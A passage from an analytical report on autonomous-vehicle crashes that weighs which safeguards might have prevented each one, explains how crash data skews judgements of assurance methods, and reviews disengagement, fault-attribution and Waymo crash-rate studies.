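The two views are compatible, because a driver can be to blame for not watching the road and a company can still be wrong to count on that driver as a safeguard. Only the company's reliance on the driver matters for judging an assurance method. Suppose the software mishandles one hazard in 1,000. If the supervisor misses 1% of those, one hazard in 100,000 gets past both. If the supervisor looks away a third of the time and misses every hazard that occurs then, the figure is one in 3,000. A safety argument that relies on the one in 100,000 figure needs evidence that real drivers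 stay that attentive after months of uneventful trips, and neither Uber's phone violations nor Tesla's 25 seconds of steering supports that assumption.

Drunk driving is a partial exception. The Philadelphia driver would have been dangerous in any car, but partial automation let her travel at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone with her hands off the wheel. Drunk driving is also foreseeable, since crashes involving alcohol accounted for 30 to 32% of US traffic deaths from 2020 to 2023.

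### Verdicts

The human column distinguishes what an attentive driver could have done from what the actual one did.

| Crash | Another sensor | Separate emergency braking | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Would not have caught it; the sensors had detected her | Volvo's would probably have prevented it or made it much less severe | Did not catch it; an attentive one probably would have |
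| Williston | Probably not, without a requirement to brake for crossing vehicles | Would not have caught it; none on the market was designed for crossing traffic | Did not catch it; an attentive one probably would have |
| Delray Beach | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably would not have caught it | Did not catch it; open for an attentive one |
| San Antonio | Open; no sensor data | Probably not with the same sensors | Did not catch it; an attentive one would have |
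| Philadelphia | Open; a lidar might have detected the car earlier | Probably not with the same sensors | Did not catch it; an attentive one at 45 mph probably would have |
| Culver City | Open | Open | Did not catch it; an attentive one probably would have |
| Mountain View | Open | Probably would not have caught it | Did not catch it; an attentive one probably would have |
| Teslas in glare, fog and dust | Radar might have helped with vehicles ahead | Open; cameras alone would share the weakness | Did not catch the nine crashes; open for attentive ones |
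| Cruise, first impact | Would not have caught it | Probably would not have caught it | Only an unusually quick one |
| Cruise, dragging | Would not have caught it with the same software | Would not have caught it without a rule to stay put | One in the car probably would have |
| Waymo, school buses | Would not have caught it | Would not have caught it | One in the car probably would have |

A lidar at Williston would very probably have registered something as large as a trailer, whatever the colour of the sky, but it is less certain that the car would have braked for it. In Philadelphia, a lidar would have given the Ford a measurement of the stopped car that did not depend on recognising its shape. To stop from 72 mph, even with very hard braking, the Ford would have needed that measurement at least 58 metres away, when the Genesis may still have been between them.

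In the Cruise crash, a separate braking system that responded only once the pedestrian was in the lane would have had no time to confirm what it had detected, but it might have reduced the impact speed.

The Cruise dragging is the clearest case of a driverless car lacking a safeguard that an ordinary car has, a person who feels the impact. The company's remote staff could have looked through the cameras, but they could not serve as a backup when the car could move before they connected.

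## How far crashes can serve as evidence

A crash happens only after every safeguard in use has failed, so crashes are a very skewed sample of how those safeguards perform. The verdict tables in the last four sections would therefore contain few successes even if testing, formal methods, monitors and backups were good at catching perception failures.

### Failures that never became crashes

Suppose a robotaxi's software makes 100 dangerous errors in a year, and a runtime monitor stops the car safely in 95 cases. The other five end in crashes. An investigator who studies those five will find that the monitor failed every time. The reports would look the same if the software had made ten errors and the monitor had stopped the car safely in five cases. To tell whether the monitor works 95% or 50% of the time, the investigator also needs to know how often it stopped the car safely, and crash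 reports don't include those cases.

Crash counts can also mislead about causes. Suppose software makes 1,000 perception errors and 20 planning errors, and safeguards keep 99% of the perception errors and half of the planning errors from causing crashes. Each kind then causes ten crashes. The equal counts don't show that perception errors are 50 times as common or that the safeguards against planning errors are much weaker.

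This bias mainly affects methods that were already in use. If a new method would catch 40% of all errors, and does equally well on the ones the monitor misses, it should catch the errors in about two of the five crashes, and that share is a fair estimate of what it would add. The verdict tables are therefore a better guide to what an unused method might have contributed than to how well tests or drivers normally work. But with only five cases, catching two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%.

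California's records show some of the failures that human drivers stopped. Companies testing there must report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) cites a count of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes between September 2014 and November 2018. Only 0.8% of disengagements in the 2014–2016 data led to a crash, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021).

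Most disengagements prevented no crash, because companies tell test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) mentions simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the manual disengagements they reported would have ended in a collision. The share among all disengagements must be lower, since Waymo does not report those that its simulations show to be harmless. But even if only one in 100 of the 159,840 disengagements prevented a crash, test drivers prevented about 1,600 crashes, 13 times as many as occurred.

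We would therefore expect the "did not catch it" verdicts for human drivers in the previous section even if most drivers were good backups. The case against relying on drivers has to be based on other evidence, such as laboratory studies of attention and Uber's records of phone use.

Some conclusions don't depend on crash rates. A single crash can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. Ford's 65 mph rule is part of the car's design, whether or not anyone crashes.

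### What developers could have found, and what they would have

Hindsight, by contrast, makes methods look better than they were. Suppose a staged crossing had a 90% chance of exposing the Tempe fault, but there was only a 50% chance that anyone would have thought of running it and a 50% chance that managers would have acted on the result. The test could have exposed the fault, but the probability that it would have done so and led managers to act is only 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%.

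The best evidence of what a developer would have done comes from documents written before the crash. Uber was already training its operators to deal with jaywalkers, NHTSA had published its poor results with crossing cars, and Ford had chosen its 65 mph limit deliberately. In these cases nobody needed a better method to discover the gap. Where no such document exists, as with the tracking reset at Tempe, judging the case means guessing what competent engineers would have noticed, and hindsight easily affects that guess.

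A company's response to a crash is weaker evidence of how it would have responded to a failed test. Uber's rewritten prediction rules show that a fix was feasible, but the company wrote them after a death, while its Arizona testing was suspended and federal investigators were involved. A failed run on a test track in 2017 would have put much less pressure on managers.

A fairer test of a monitor would be to run it on the Tempe log and on recordings of thousands of harmless crossings, then count the alarms in both. A monitor that flagged Elaine Herzberg but also flagged every tenth pedestrian would probably not have stayed in use. Uber may have had the recordings for such a test, but outsiders have only the crash log.

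### Missing and redacted records

The most serious gap is in the data from San Antonio, the better of the two Ford crashes for judging the sensors. The car's BlueCruise module should have stored what the sensors detected and how confident the software was, along with camera images from two seconds before impact to three seconds after, but it stored nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was to blame, but the NTSB points out that police filmed the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The agency never found out why the module stored no data. The data the car sent wirelessly to Ford ended about five and a half minutes before the crash.

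Investigators also depended on Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data that did exist. They could not even have established that BlueCruise was on without Ford's help.

Other crashes may never reach the public databases. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers had filed fewer than ten each. Most of Tesla's reports began with data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford had not designed its system to detect reportable crashes. The NTSB concludes that crashes involving partial automation are probably under-reported, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking carmakers.

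Tesla's data and labelling also have limits, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting of crashes in poor visibility. The nine crashes NHTSA identified are therefore best treated as a minimum.

Companies may also black out parts of the reports they file. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged but redacted the narrative, the software version and the operating-area field. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there, which would be a perception failure, or stopped because the drivers were unresponsive, and the public reports don't show which. The Dutch regulator that approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving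 in April 2026 also sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

Redaction also affects research. In *CRASH*, Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) excluded reports with missing or redacted narratives from their study of NHTSA's database. This left 1,764 of 1,790 reports on automated driving systems, but only 352 of 2,582 on driver assistance.

### Results from the companies involved

Several of the findings that a crash would have been avoided come from companies with a stake in the result. Uber ran the Tempe replay, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, and Tesla judged how many of the nine crashes its updated detector might have affected.

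These results still have some value. An independent track test supports Volvo's result. Tesla had no obvious reason to understate the benefit of its own update, so its figure of three crashes out of nine is more likely too high than too low. Uber's replay is harder to assess because the public record contains no outside check.

### What the NTSB wants cars to record

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the US transportation department in 2017 to define the data that investigators need, and asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record it. In 2026 the NTSB judged both bodies' responses unacceptable, closed the requests and replaced them.

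In its letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2026) asks that new cars with partial automation notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. It also asks that they record, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or did not activate when requested, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults in systems such as emergency braking and driver monitoring.

This would quickly answer basic questions, such as whether BlueCruise was on, but it would not have explained the San Antonio crash, because the minimum list does not mention detected objects, their labels, confidence levels or camera images. A record could show that emergency braking was working and never activated, without showing whether the radar had picked up the Honda. NHTSA could go beyond the minimum, but it has already dropped one plan to consider adding automation data to the rule on crash recorders. A 2024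 change to that rule extends the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds, which is long enough to cover the 12 seconds when the Honda was in view, but it does not add automation data.

### How often perception is at fault

Several studies have tried to measure what share of crashes or disengagements comes from perception failures. Khan and colleagues sorted California's disengagement reports by the descriptions companies gave and cited an earlier study of 5,731 disengagements. Silva and colleagues used a language model to classify 2,168 crash reports by the part of the system that failed.

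| Sample | Perception | Prediction | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagements, 2014–2018 | 21% | Not separate | 35% |
| California disengagements, 2022 | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| California disengagements, 2023 | 12% | 30% | 9% |
| NHTSA crash reports, 2021–2025 | 57% | Not separate | 7% |

The shift between 2022 and 2023 is too large to reflect technology alone. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and only 4% of the descriptions across both years were distinct. One company's stock phrases can therefore change the figures for the whole state. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) used a clustering program on the 2023 reports and attributed 1,926 of 6,584, or 29%, to wrong predictions that led to a bad motion plan. This agrees with Khan and colleagues but adds little independent support because it comes from the same reports.

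The 57% figure for crashes is even less reliable. Five researchers from the same group as Silva and colleagues checked 50 cases. The model had identified the right subsystem in only 46% of them, even though an answer counted as correct if just one reviewer approved it. In up to 68% of cases, reviewers thought the report contained too little information to tell. The model also had no category for prediction failures, so it had to classify them as something else.

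One study identified the vehicle's system as the primary cause in 69% of the reports it examined, which is hard to reconcile with studies of fault. *CrashML Analyzer* (2026) examined 563 California crash reports and found the automated vehicle fully at fault in 22.6% and not at fault in 69.4%. The studies use different samples and definitions, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

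Even with perfect records, it would be hard to assign each crash a single cause. In the Tempe crash, the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and predicted her path incorrectly, so one analyst might reasonably attribute the crash to perception and another to prediction. There is no reliable figure yet for the share of crashes caused by perception failures.

### Waymo's crash rate

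Crash rates avoid part of the selection problem because they also count the miles driven without a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, but people often don't report minor crashes to the police. To make the two sets of crashes comparable, the researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out interstates and freeways because driverless Waymos did not yet use them.

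They found 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that Waymo's crash rate was lower.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
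| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall result is strong. Waymo drove a different mix of miles across the four cities than people did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage still gives a difference of 67%. The rate for hitting other vehicles from behind is also encouraging for perception, since a car that often failed to detect stopped or slowing traffic would have more of these crashes. For pedestrians and cyclists, the intervals are too wide to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than people.

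The data also provide little evidence about deaths. Human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, and at that rate Waymo would have had about 1.1 in the miles it drove. It had none, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none over that distance.

The study has other limits. The judgements about police reporting are subjective, and nearly all the accounts contained redactions. Crashes causing injury were 81% less common, but about half the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The comparison covers only Waymo because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage data. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

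### What a low rate says about one method

A crash rate reflects everything that affects a fleet's safety, including the software, the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads and help from remote staff. Waymo's low rate is good evidence that the combination worked on those streets in those years. It cannot show how many crashes the company's simulations prevented, because the fleet never drove without the other safeguards.

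A system with a low crash rate can also have a serious fault. Waymo's cars drove past school buses with active signals without hitting anybody, so a crash count would not include those violations. The software release that triggered them also came eight months after the study period ended, so the study could not have covered it.

To measure how well one method works, a company would have to vary that method while keeping everything else the same, or record each failure the method stopped. For example, a monitor could run silently on part of a fleet, and engineers could count how often it raised an alarm before a test driver had to take over. They would also need to count false alarms and takeovers that came without an alarm. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar figures on its detector for degraded camera visibility.
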